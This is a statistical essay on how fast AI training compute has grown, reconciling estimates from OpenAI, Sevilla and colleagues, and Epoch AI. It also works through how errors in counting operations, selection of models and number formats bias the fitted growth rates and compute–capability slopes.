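Here b is 0.67 orders of magnitude per year, so the standard error is 0.027. A 90 percent interval of 1.645 standard errors either way runs from about 4.25x to 5.2x, which agrees with the published range. Epoch AI's headline figure for the same analysis is 4.4x a year instead of 4.7x, and Epoch AI does not explain the difference. The lower figure is inside the interval, and it gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, compared with 5.4 months for 4.7x.

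Neither method accounts for uncertainty about which models belong on the list, because the bootstrap samples from the list the researchers chose and the formula uses that same list.

### What the studies found

| Source | Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* | 15 large systems, 2012 to 2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 models, 1952 to 2010 | 1.5x | 21.3 |
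| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 models, 2010 to 2022 | 4.4x | 5.6 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 |
| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models, about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 |

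OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AI and compute*, fitted its trend line to results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. The line therefore tracks growth in the most compute-intensive results. OpenAI also listed some important results that had needed little compute, including the original Transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, but left them out of the fit. AlphaGo Zero, one of DeepMind's Go programs, came out four months after the Transformer and, by OpenAI's figures, used about 18,000 times as much compute.

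OpenAI first published the doubling time of the best-fitting line as 3.5 months and later as 3.4. The original caption, preserved by the research group AI Impacts, gives it as 3.43 months. In an addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. It aimed only for the right order of magnitude in the older estimates, because many papers left out details of the computers used.

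Sevilla and colleagues also found slow growth followed by fast growth. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months (interval 17 to 29), roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2010 it doubled every 5.6 months (interval 5.0 to 6.2). They chose 2010 as the start of the deep-learning era because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips by then. Starting in 2012, the year of AlexNet, would have changed the doubling time only slightly, to 5.7 months.

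Their third period is more debatable. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the existing trend implied. Sevilla and colleagues treated these as a separate large-scale group, in which compute doubled only about every ten months. They first picked out the group by eye on the chart, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. They settled on models whose log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time.

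Lowering this threshold to 0.54 enlarges the group from 20 models to 32 and lengthens its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the slower growth doesn't depend on exactly where the boundary lies. However, the researchers are "not confident" that the models form a distinct group at all. Their main argument is that companies had started to spend far more than before. They cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, but describe such figures as rough.

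Splitting the data by field gave doubling times of 4.8 months for language and 6.0 for vision. For game-playing systems, the best estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval ran from −4.1 to 35.5. A negative doubling time means compute fell over time in some bootstrap samples. With 13 models for games as different as poker and Go, there was no usable trend.

### Why the 2018 and 2022 results differ

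OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months, much shorter than the 5.6 months in the 2022 study. To find out why, Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend in their own data separately for OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to DeepMind's AlphaZero in December 2017, and for the years after it. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Period | All models | Without large-scale models |
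|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |

Fitting 31 models from the same years, about twice as many as OpenAI used, gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. This is close to OpenAI's result, so the small size of OpenAI's sample does not explain that result.

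Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or OpenAI mixed two trends by fitting one line to ordinary and large-scale models together. They prefer the second, partly because the single trend failed to predict later growth. They cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did almost three years earlier.

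Their own results support the choice of period more strongly. Extending the data to 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, with or without the large-scale models. Within OpenAI's years, removing those models lengthens it only from 3.7 to 4.5 months.

Growth over the whole period was slower than in either part of it because the fitted line drops between the two parts. For all models, the first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twenty times lower. A single line through all the data is therefore flatter than either.

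The twentyfold drop in December 2017 probably reflects a change in the mix of models rather than a cut in developers' training compute. The AlphaGo systems raise the end of the first line, while the second period has twice as many models in fewer years, many of them small. A trend fitted to a short period is especially sensitive to such changes, as the wide intervals for the two parts show. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time described large systems reasonably well up to 2017, but it did not hold afterwards.

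### How the choice of models changes the answer

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study. The recent doubling time lengthened slightly, from 5.6 to 5.9 months, although the new data also covered two more years. Sevilla and colleagues had expected a larger sample to contain more small models and to shorten the doubling time. The new growth rate, 4.1x a year with an interval of 3.7x to 4.6x, was well within the uncertainty of the old one.

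Growth was faster for frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their compute grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. The number ten is arbitrary, so Epoch AI repeated the fit with every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. The growth rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year.

Changing the definition itself had a much larger effect. The 2022 rule for large-scale models set the threshold at 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time. When Epoch AI applied that rule to the 2024 data, it found growth of 3.7x a year, with an interval of 3.4x to 4.0x. That interval doesn't overlap with the one for the top ten, even though both come from the same database. Over ten years, growth at 5.3x a year produces 36 times as much compute as growth at 3.7x.

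Epoch AI prefers the top-ten rule because it is less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. The older rule is probably more sensitive because it compares each model with the average of its time. Adding many small models to the database lowers that average, so models well below the frontier can pass the threshold. The number of small models in the database does not affect the top-ten rule.

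Restricting the data to language models raises the growth rate. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017, when the Transformer appeared, to May 2024. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth to language models starting out small and catching up with the overall frontier around 2020, when GPT-3 came out. For the ten largest language models, growth after mid-2020 was 5.0x a year, with a wide interval of 3.1x to 7.3x because the estimate rests on only four years of data. Allowing the fitted line to jump in 2020, as well as change slope, gives 6.7x, and Epoch AI accepts that growth of up to 7x would also fit the evidence.

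Fits for single companies are even less certain. Training compute for the largest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta grew 5.3x, 4.9x and 7.1x a year, respectively, over periods that began between 2012 and 2017. The interval for OpenAI is 2.5x to 10.2x. Using only its flagship GPT models would roughly double the estimate to 10.9x, but there are only five of them, and the interval is 4.0x to 62.6x.

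Epoch AI summarises these results as growth of 4x to 5x a year. This range fairly describes notable and frontier models in recent years, but it is a judgement based on several fits, not a statistical interval. Some results fall outside it, such as 3.7x for the old definition and 9.5x for language models.

### The slowdown around 2018

The growth rate for frontier models has changed since 2010. Epoch AI compared a straight line with one that bends at some date and found that the bent line fits better, with growth of 4.2x a year after about 2018 (interval 3.6x to 4.9x).

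A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with the fit but worsens with each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. The bent line scored 202 against 222 for the straight line, and it scored better in all of the bootstrap samples. For notable models as a whole, however, the straight line scored slightly better, at 1,352 against 1,358.

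Earlier analyses had found similar results. In Sevilla and colleagues' analysis, the training compute of large-scale models grew only 2.3x a year after late 2015. In 2023, Andrew Lohn used Epoch AI's data with a different definition of the frontier and found slower growth after about 2017. These analyses share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations.

The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI left both out of its preferred fit because they are unusual in that most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them lowers estimated growth after the bend from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Both came out in 2017, shortly before the bend, and had very high compute estimates, so they raise the fitted line at that point, making it steeper before and flatter afterwards.

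Allowing the line to jump as well as bend weakens this effect, because the later part no longer has to start where the earlier part ends. The table shows annual growth after the break.

| | Line bends | Line bends and can jump |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master and Zero included | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |
| AlphaGo Master and Zero excluded | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

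The corresponding doubling times range from 5.3 to 6.9 months. Epoch AI calls these 90 percent intervals in some places and 80 percent intervals in others, so it is unclear which level applies.

OpenAI's chart put AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's more recent table of notable models lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over 200 times lower, and doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, AlphaGo Zero used only a tenth as much compute as GNMT had a year earlier, and it was never an outlier. Including it at that value would make little difference to the trend, so the fits that exclude it would be the better guide.

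The revision would also affect the 2018 result. Measured only from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time would rise from 3.3 months to 5.8. But growth at the frontier before 2017 was very fast even without AlphaGo Zero, with compute doubling every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT.

The record holders in the same table show that the slowdown came between late 2016 and mid-2019. GNMT set a record of 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016. Until mid-2019 only one model passed it, a 2018 image classifier called ResNeXt-101 32x48d, which used 1.3 times as much compute. Rapid growth then resumed, and by May 2020 GPT-3 had raised the record to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The record grew 10.9x a year from AlexNet to GNMT, 2.9x from GNMT to GPT-3 and 4.2x from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

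Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record holders, since a few outliers can dominate the trend. GNMT is a good example because its compute is uncertain by a factor of about three. If its true compute were a third of the estimate, the first two rates would be 8.3x and 3.9x, which would still show a slowdown but not much of a pause.

The date of the break is uncertain too. For the bent line fitted without the AlphaGo models, the interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI warns that the date and the growth rates are not robust, because they depend on where the break falls, whether outliers are included and whether the line is allowed to jump. It concludes that growth of about 4x a year best describes the frontier since 2018, but is not confident in this interpretation.

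The cause is also unclear. Epoch AI suggests that before 2018 developers were using much less compute than they could have. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could expand quickly on small clusters of chips. Going beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. Epoch AI regards this explanation as plausible but unproven.

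Sevilla and colleagues suggested four explanations for the slower growth of their large-scale group: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of training on many chips at once, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. The chip shortage came too late to explain a break in 2018. If there were undisclosed models, the slowdown would be partly an illusion, because the published record would miss some of the growth in compute.

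Growth in the training compute of notable models shows no sign of slowing. Their compute grew 3.2x a year from 2010 to June 2020, less than the 4.1x a year for the period up to 2024, and Epoch AI could not rule out that growth had accelerated. The compute of frontier models grew 6.9x a year up to June 2020. The two rates have since converged, so 4x to 5x a year describes both groups better in recent years than it did before 2020.

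### The current figure

In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed training compute for frontier language models growing 5x a year since 2020. The 90 percent interval is 4x to 6x, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6.0 months. The 2024 analysis gave the same central figure but a much wider interval, 3.1x to 7.3x. The methods differ, since the dashboard follows the five largest language models and the 2024 analysis followed the ten largest.

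There is little documentation for the most recent part of this trend. According to Epoch AI, the line for the top five has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that increase takes 5.7 years, so a line starting in January 2020 would reach that level in autumn 2025, a year before the dashboard's latest update. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings in 2026 still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run.

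If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing 5x a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Developers may have trained a model with that much compute without publishing enough information to estimate it, or growth may have slowed. We can't tell which from the published estimates, so the 5x figure is better evidence about the years up to 2025 than about 2026.

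## How counting errors affect a fitted growth rate

In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim argues that the ambiguity over multiply-adds hardly matters while training compute doubles every six months, but he gives no calculation. He ranked the weaknesses of compute metrics by how important he felt they were and put this one last, behind utilization, number formats and running costs. His argument also assumes that researchers have dealt with the other weaknesses. The worked examples below are new illustrations with round numbers, not published results.

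They all start from one equation:

log₁₀(measured compute) = log₁₀(true compute) + error

An error of zero means the estimate is right, +0.30 means it is twice the true value, and −0.30 means it is half.

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the models' log compute, with weights that depend only on the dates, so it splits into two parts:

fitted slope = slope of the true values + slope of the errors

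The slope of the errors is the slope of a line fitted to the errors plotted against date. Researchers can't calculate it because they don't know the true values. But the equation shows that even large errors don't change the fitted growth rate if they have no trend over time.

### Constant error

If researchers count every multiply-add as one operation instead of two, every estimate is half of what it should be. Every error is then −0.30 on the log10 scale, so the errors have a slope of zero. In the earlier fit to AlexNet, GNMT, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4, the average log compute would fall from 23.00 to 22.70, but each model would stay as far from the average as before. The slope would therefore still be 0.68 orders of magnitude per year, or 4.8x a year. Dividing every estimate by a thousand wouldn't change the slope either.

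An error that changes every estimate by the same factor shifts the level of the fitted line but not its slope, whatever the rate of growth. The line through the five models reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in August 2025. Halving every estimate moves that date to January 2026, about five months later. Halving always delays the date by one doubling time, so Heim's point about fast growth applies here. The same error would have caused a 21-month delay before 2010, when compute doubled every 21 months.

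Sevilla and colleagues made a similar point about which models to include. Less-cited papers tend to describe experiments that use less compute, so adding more of them evenly across every era would lower the fitted line without changing its slope. In practice, they expected the additions to be uneven, because obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than those from decades ago.

Mistakes about multiply-adds are unlikely to affect a whole database, since researchers who know about the problem convert the figures. Some records may be missed, and their effect on the growth rate depends on their dates. Halving AlexNet's compute alone raises the growth rate of the five models from 4.8x to 5.0x, because AlexNet is the earliest and has the most influence on the slope. Halving GPT-3's alone changes almost nothing, because its date is close to the average. If half of all records had the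 mistake, regardless of year, the result would be a small constant error of −0.15 in log10 units plus a small random error with a standard deviation of 0.15.

### Random error

Random errors vary from model to model without a pattern. In any particular set of models they will have some slope by accident, but it is as likely to be positive as negative. The fitted growth rate is therefore right on average and only becomes less certain. Its standard error, which measures how far the fitted slope typically lies from the true one, is:

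standard error = residual scatter / (spread of dates × √number of models)

Residual scatter is the typical vertical distance between the models and the fitted line, and the spread of dates is their standard deviation. Random estimation errors increase the scatter, but the two combine as squares:

total scatter = √(true scatter² + error²)

This is why small errors add little to the total scatter when models differ widely. An error a fifth as large as the true scatter increases the total scatter by only 2 percent.

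This example assumes 100 models released at an even pace over 12 years, so their release dates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. Their true compute grows 4.4x a year, with a scatter of one order of magnitude around the trend line. The table shows how random errors as large as Epoch AI's confidence grades allow would affect the fitted growth rate. A 90 percent interval of a factor of 3 either way, for example, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29 orders of magnitude.

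| 90 percent range of each estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Increase in standard error | 90 percent interval for annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | None | 3.9x to 4.9x |
| Within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | 4 percent | 3.9x to 4.9x |
| Within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | 17 percent | 3.9x to 5.0x |
| Within a factor of 31 | 0.91 | 35 percent | 3.8x to 5.1x |

In the last row, every estimate is as uncertain as Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, yet the growth rate is only slightly less certain than with perfect data.

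A scatter of one order of magnitude around the trend is realistic. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis repeatedly fitted the trend to 90% of the models and predicted the compute of the rest. The mean squared error was 3.27 for notable models and 0.74 for frontier models. If these figures refer to base-10 logarithms, the typical prediction error was 1.8 orders of magnitude for notable models and 0.86 for frontier models. Random errors would therefore matter even less for notable models than in the table, and slightly more for frontier models.

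The scatter of real data around a fitted line includes both differences between models and errors in the compute estimates. A published interval for the growth rate therefore already allows for independent random errors, even if nobody added them explicitly.

Random errors matter more when a fit includes few models. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 were too high by a factor of 31, correcting it would lower the growth rate of the five-model fit from 4.8x to 4.3x. If the estimate were too low by the same factor, correcting it would raise the growth rate to 5.4x.

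A shorter period also makes the fitted growth rate less certain. Halving the period halves the spread of dates and, at a steady pace of publication, the number of models, so the standard error becomes 2.8 times as large. Epoch AI's interval for February 2022 to May 2024, 1.5x to 11.8x, is about nine times as wide on a logarithmic scale as its interval for the whole period from 2010 to May 2024. Most of this uncertainty comes from real differences between models, so better estimates of each model's compute would do little to reduce it.

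The table also assumes the errors are independent, but models from the same year may share an error, for instance if researchers fill in unknown hardware with that year's average chip speed. Suppose the 100 models came out in ten batches of ten, and each batch had one shared error with a 90 percent range of a factor of 10. The errors would then cancel across ten batches instead of 100 models, and the interval for the growth rate would widen from 3.9x–5.0x to 3.5x–5.6x. A shared error affects the growth rate much less if the models that share it are spread across the whole period, because it then shifts early and late estimates alike.

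### The noise test of 2022

In their bootstrap, Sevilla and colleagues allowed for random error by multiplying each estimate by a factor drawn from a log-uniform distribution between one half and two. A factor between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2, so the noise is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it.

Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within about a factor of two. They based this on a comparison in Epoch AI's guide, where counting operations and estimating from hardware gave results within a factor of 1.7 of each other.

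Noise of this kind has a standard deviation of 0.17 orders of magnitude. If the scatter around the line is 1.0 order of magnitude, the noise increases the standard error by only 1.5 percent. The published intervals are consistent with an effect this small. For the 98 models from 2010 to 2022, the standard formula without added noise gives a 95 percent interval of 5.0 to 6.4 months for the doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues included the noise and reported 5.0 to 6.2 months.

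The range may be too narrow. Two methods can agree and still be wrong, for example if both leave out a stage of training that the developer never mentioned. The models in the comparison are also well documented, so their estimates are probably better than average. But these objections matter little for the growth rate, because even errors of a factor of 31 would barely widen the interval if they were random and independent.

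A more serious limitation is that the test draws a separate factor for every model, so the simulated errors have no trend on average. If the estimates had been accurate in 2010 but had gradually risen to twice the true values by 2022, the test would have produced an equally narrow interval around the wrong growth rate. It shows that the trend can withstand random errors, but it doesn't establish whether the real errors are random.

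Sevilla and colleagues also considered outright mistakes. They attached their reasoning to each entry in the dataset so that readers could check it, and reported that few people had suggested corrections. This is only mildly reassuring, because published calculations may go unchecked. Epoch AI's worked example for the 2017 Transformer uses the wrong input length for the attention blocks, and it appears in both the guide and the later Epoch AI database documentation.

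### Drifting error

An error that changes steadily with time adds its own slope to the trend. If estimates are correct at the start of a period of T years and too high by a factor of F at the end, with the error building up evenly in between, then:

measured growth factor = true growth factor × F^(1/T)

A counting error that grows to a factor of two over 12 years multiplies the apparent annual growth factor by 2^(1/12), or 1.06, so true growth of 4.4x a year would look like 4.7x. If the error grew that much in two years, the multiplier would be 1.41 and growth would look like 6.2x. The table gives the apparent growth rate for other cases in which true growth is 4.4x.

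| Overestimate at the end of the period | Over 12 years | Over 5 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 4.7x | 5.1x | 6.2x |
| Factor of 3 | 4.8x | 5.5x | 7.6x |
| Factor of 10 | 5.3x | 7.0x | 13.9x |

If later estimates are too low instead, growth looks slower than it is. An error of a factor of two would reduce a growth rate of 4.4x a year to 4.2x if the data cover 12 years, and to 3.1x if they cover two years.

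Moderate drift in compute estimates has little effect on claims about the long-run trend, but it can undermine claims about a recent acceleration or slowdown. If the estimates behind Epoch AI's figure of 5x a year for frontier language models had drifted upwards by a factor of two over six years, the true rate would be about 4.5x a year, which is still within the published interval. If all of that drift had happened in the last two years, a fit to those two years alone would overstate the annual growth factor by 41 percent.

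A sudden change in how operations are counted distorts a long trend more than a gradual change of the same size. If every paper counted a multiply-add as one operation for the first six years of a 12-year period and as two for the last six, true growth of 4.4x a year would look like 4.8x, compared with 4.7x if the change had been gradual. The sudden change adds 1.5 times as much to the slope because it fully affects every model in the second half.

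Collecting more models does not reduce this kind of error. In the example with 100 models, the standard error of the slope is 0.029 orders of magnitude per year, and a twofold drift over 12 years shifts the slope by 0.025. With 400 models, the standard error would fall to 0.014, but the shift would still be 0.025. A larger database can therefore produce a narrower confidence interval that is more likely to miss the true growth rate.

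Drift matters less, in relative terms, when growth is fast. When compute doubles every 5.6 months, a twofold drift over 12 years shortens the apparent doubling time to 5.4 months, a change of 4 percent. When it doubles every 21.3 months, as it did before 2010, the same drift shortens the doubling time to 18.6 months, a change of 13 percent. Heim's argument from the six-month doubling is therefore stronger for drift than for constant error, which doesn't change the slope at any growth rate.

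Heim recommended measuring hardware trends by the speed chips achieve in real workloads instead of the peak speed on their data sheets. In an analysis of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found that utilization, the ratio of achieved speed to peak speed, rose by about 1.1x a year (90 percent interval 1.0x to 1.2x), using figures for only 22 models. Hardware-based compute estimates that assume constant utilization would miss this growth.

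*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that trend lines based on imperfect hardware measures no longer describe the growth of compute well. Speed in FLOP/s and memory bandwidth give a chip's theoretical maximum performance, not what it achieves, and they become harder to compare as developers adopt chips with different designs. This criticism is about hardware measures, but it also applies to training compute estimated from peak speeds. If chips always achieved the same fraction of their maximum, using the maximum would inflate every estimate by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. The paper's argument implies that this fraction will vary more as designs diverge, which could distort the growth rate.

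One way to look for drift is to calculate the growth rate another way. Epoch AI estimated separate trends for the three main factors behind growth in training compute, multiplied them together and compared the result with the trend in recorded compute. It found no statistically significant difference. This makes a large drift less likely, but the uncertainty was wide enough that a drift of 1.1x a year could have gone undetected. The two methods are also not fully independent, because when a compute estimate comes from a model's hardware, an error in the number of chips would affect both results.

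### Selecting the largest estimates

Even random errors can bias a trend if researchers use the estimates to decide which models to include. An overestimate makes a model more likely to enter Epoch AI's top ten, and an underestimate may keep out a model that belongs there.

If researchers estimate ten training runs that used the same amount of compute, each with an independent random error, and report the largest estimate as the frontier, that figure will usually be too high. If the errors are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the largest estimate lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value on a log scale. The reported frontier is then about 2.8 times too high if the estimates are good to within a factor of 3, and about 8.6 times too high if they are good to within a factor of 10.

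If the quality of the estimates stays the same, this bias is constant and affects only the level, not the growth rate. But if developers disclosed less over time and the typical range widened from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10 over five years, the bias would grow from 2.8x to 8.6x. True growth of 4x a year would then look like 5x, even though each estimate would still be as likely to be too low as too high.

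Ten runs of equal size are an extreme case. When one run is much larger than the rest, moderate errors rarely change which run has the largest estimate. If true compute varies between the ten runs with a standard deviation of a factor of 2, the largest estimate exceeds the largest true value by a factor of about 1.5 at the better data quality and 3.8 at the worse. If quality fell from the better level to the worse over five years, true growth of 4x a year would look like 4.8x. This bias is smaller than with equal runs, but still large enough to matter when researchers are trying to tell 4x from 5x.

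The error also grows with the number of candidates. At the better quality, the largest estimate would be about 4.5 times too high with 50 equal runs, compared with 2.8 times with ten. If the number of runs rose from ten to 50 over a decade, growth of 4x a year would look like 4.2x.

AlphaGo Zero may be a real example. If Epoch AI's current figure for its training compute is right, the program was at the top of OpenAI's trend only because its compute was overestimated more than 200-fold.

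The trend for notable models is less exposed to this bias because compute is not a criterion for notability. However, the 2022 study removed five models whose estimated compute was far below that of others of their time. Models with underestimated compute are more likely to be removed this way, so the exclusion also slightly favours high estimates. The study's large-scale group is more vulnerable because Sevilla and colleagues defined it entirely by estimated compute.

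### When compute is the explanatory variable

In all of these examples, the fitted line predicts compute. Researchers who study how capability depends on compute instead put compute on the horizontal axis and use it to predict a measure such as a benchmark score. Random errors in compute then bias the slope.

Researchers have overestimated the compute of some models with the highest recorded values, so these models score lower than expected for their recorded compute. Some models with the lowest recorded values score higher than expected because their compute was underestimated. Both errors flatten the fitted line of score against compute.

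Statisticians call this attenuation or regression dilution. It is a familiar problem in medicine, where researchers relate diseases to risk factors, such as blood pressure, that they can't measure exactly. Keogh, Shaw and colleagues (2020), in *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, set out the basic theory and some simple corrections. With one explanatory variable and errors unrelated to its true value, the flattening has a simple formula, which *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* also gives:

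measured slope = true slope × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The variances for compute are those of its logarithm. The table shows the fraction of the true slope that remains for two groups of models, one where true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and one where it is half an order of magnitude.

| 90 percent range of each estimate | Wide group (1.0) | Narrow group (0.5) |
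|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 92 percent | 75 percent |
| Within a factor of 10 | 73 percent | 40 percent |
| Within a factor of 31 | 55 percent | 23 percent |

Errors of a factor of 10 hardly changed the interval for the growth rate in the earlier example, but here they reduce the slope by a quarter in the wide group and by more than half in the narrow one. The reduction is larger when comparing only models of similar size because the errors are larger relative to the real differences between them.

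Suppose that a benchmark score truly rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. With errors of a factor of 10 in the wide group, the fitted line would rise by only 7.3 points. A forecaster using that line would estimate that gaining 20 points takes about 550 times as much compute, when it really takes 100 times as much.

A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the flattened slope more precise. Errors that average out to zero also cancel in the fitted relationship if they are in the vertical-axis quantity, but not if they are in the horizontal-axis quantity. *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias* warns against the common assumption that they cancel in both cases.

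Researchers can correct the slope if they know the size of the errors. *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) describes how to estimate that size from a validity study or from repeated measurements of the same individuals. For training compute, the equivalent of a repeated measurement would be to estimate the same model's compute both by counting operations and from hardware. The difference between the two estimates would indicate the size of the errors, as long as the methods did not share them. But this is possible only for well-documented models, so a correction based on them would probably be too small for the rest.

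Berglund also notes that a correction is not always appropriate. A researcher who wants to predict a new model's score from an equally rough estimate of its compute should use the flattened slope, since it describes how scores relate to estimates. The corrected slope estimates how much scores would change if developers actually used more compute.

Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, used three examples from heart research to show that random error can make a relationship look stronger as well as weaker when an analysis includes another explanatory variable. Something similar can happen when researchers include a model's release date to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Newer models tend to use more compute, so an analysis can attribute to the date improvements that the noisy compute figures fail to explain.

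Suppose that scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute and by another 3 points a year because of better algorithms. Compute grows 4x a year, with a scatter of one order of magnitude around the trend, and estimates of compute are accurate to within a factor of 10. A fit to these estimates would give 7.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is too low, and 4.6 points a year from better algorithms, which is about 50% too high.

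Some random errors don't flatten the slope. When researchers know a model's chips and training time but not its utilization, they often fill in a typical value. True compute then varies around the estimate, and a high estimate is no more likely to be an overestimate than a low one. As long as true utilization is unrelated to the size of the training run, the fitted slope is less certain but still right on average. Choosing the largest of several such estimates doesn't favour overestimates either.

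The same reasoning applies to dates, the explanatory variable in the growth trend. Models come out after their training ends, and the delay varies. If the typical delay stays the same from year to year, it shifts the fitted line without flattening it. At 4.4x a year, a delay that varies by four months around its average adds about 0.2 orders of magnitude of scatter, slightly more than the noise that Sevilla and colleagues added to their compute estimates.

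## Counting errors that change over time

Errors bias the fitted growth rate only if they change over time, so the trend's reliability depends on whether compute estimates have the same errors today as in 2010. Since then, developers have moved to shorter number formats, put more work into the later stages of training, published less about their models and started using a wider variety of chips. Some of these changes make the recorded number of operations wrong, while others change only how much each operation contributes to the finished model.

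### Number formats

Chips store numbers as strings of bits. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number only two or three. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second.

Most developers trained models in a 32-bit format before 2019. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traces the spread of the two 16-bit formats that came next, FP16 and BF16. Each reached about half of new models by its third year and became the default within five. Training in 8 bits is now emerging and could become standard by around 2028. Training in 4 bits may follow, but developers still struggle to keep it stable.

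Shorter number formats account for part of the growth in compute. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the speed of AI chips at a fixed 16 bits rose 36 percent a year, with further gains from new formats and specialised circuits. If moving from 32 to 8 bits made chips four times as fast over ten years, it would add about 15 percent a year and raise total growth in chip speed from 1.36x to 1.56x a year.

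Epoch AI counts every operation equally, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers adds as much to a model's training compute as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. For some older models, it also records operations on whole numbers. The main alternative is to weight each operation by its number of bits. US export controls on chips do this with a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers.

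A bit-weighted count would give a lower growth rate, because recent models use numbers with fewer bits. The table shows how much lower in four hypothetical cases, assuming that models are released at an even pace and that every developer switches format suddenly.

| Period and switch | Growth with equal weights | Growth weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2026, from 32 to 16 bits in 2020 | 4.4x | 4.1x |
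| Six years, from 16 to 8 bits halfway through | 5x | 4.2x |
| Six years, from 16 to 4 bits halfway through | 5x | 3.5x |
| Two years, from 16 to 8 bits halfway through | 5x | 3.0x |

The first case is close to what happened, and it lengthens the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.9 months. The second is more extreme than what has happened so far, since 8-bit training was still new in 2025, but 4.2x is still within Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x for frontier language models. The effect is large only if training jumps to 4 bits or the period is very short.

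Weighting by bits also assumes that an 8-bit operation is worth half as much as a 16-bit one, and there is little reason to expect that. Training adjusts each parameter in many small steps, and a model can learn just as well from rounded numbers if the rounding errors stay small. In 2025, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format and reported that it needed no more training text than in 8 bits. Under bit weighting, the 4-bit run would count as using half as much compute to reach the same result.

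If a shorter format does slow learning, researchers can measure by how much. If a model needs 5 percent more training text in 8 bits than in 16 to perform equally well, an 8-bit operation is worth about 95 percent of a 16-bit one. If a format is so short that training fails, its operations are worth nothing. A fixed weight per bit can't account for these differences, because the value of an operation depends on whether the format is precise enough for the task.

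The two counts also measure different things. If a developer runs the same chips for the same time but switches from 16 to 8 bits, the number of operations roughly doubles, while the bit-weighted total stays the same. The bit-weighted total roughly measures how much hardware the developer used, while the plain total measures how much arithmetic went into the model and is better for relating compute to capability.

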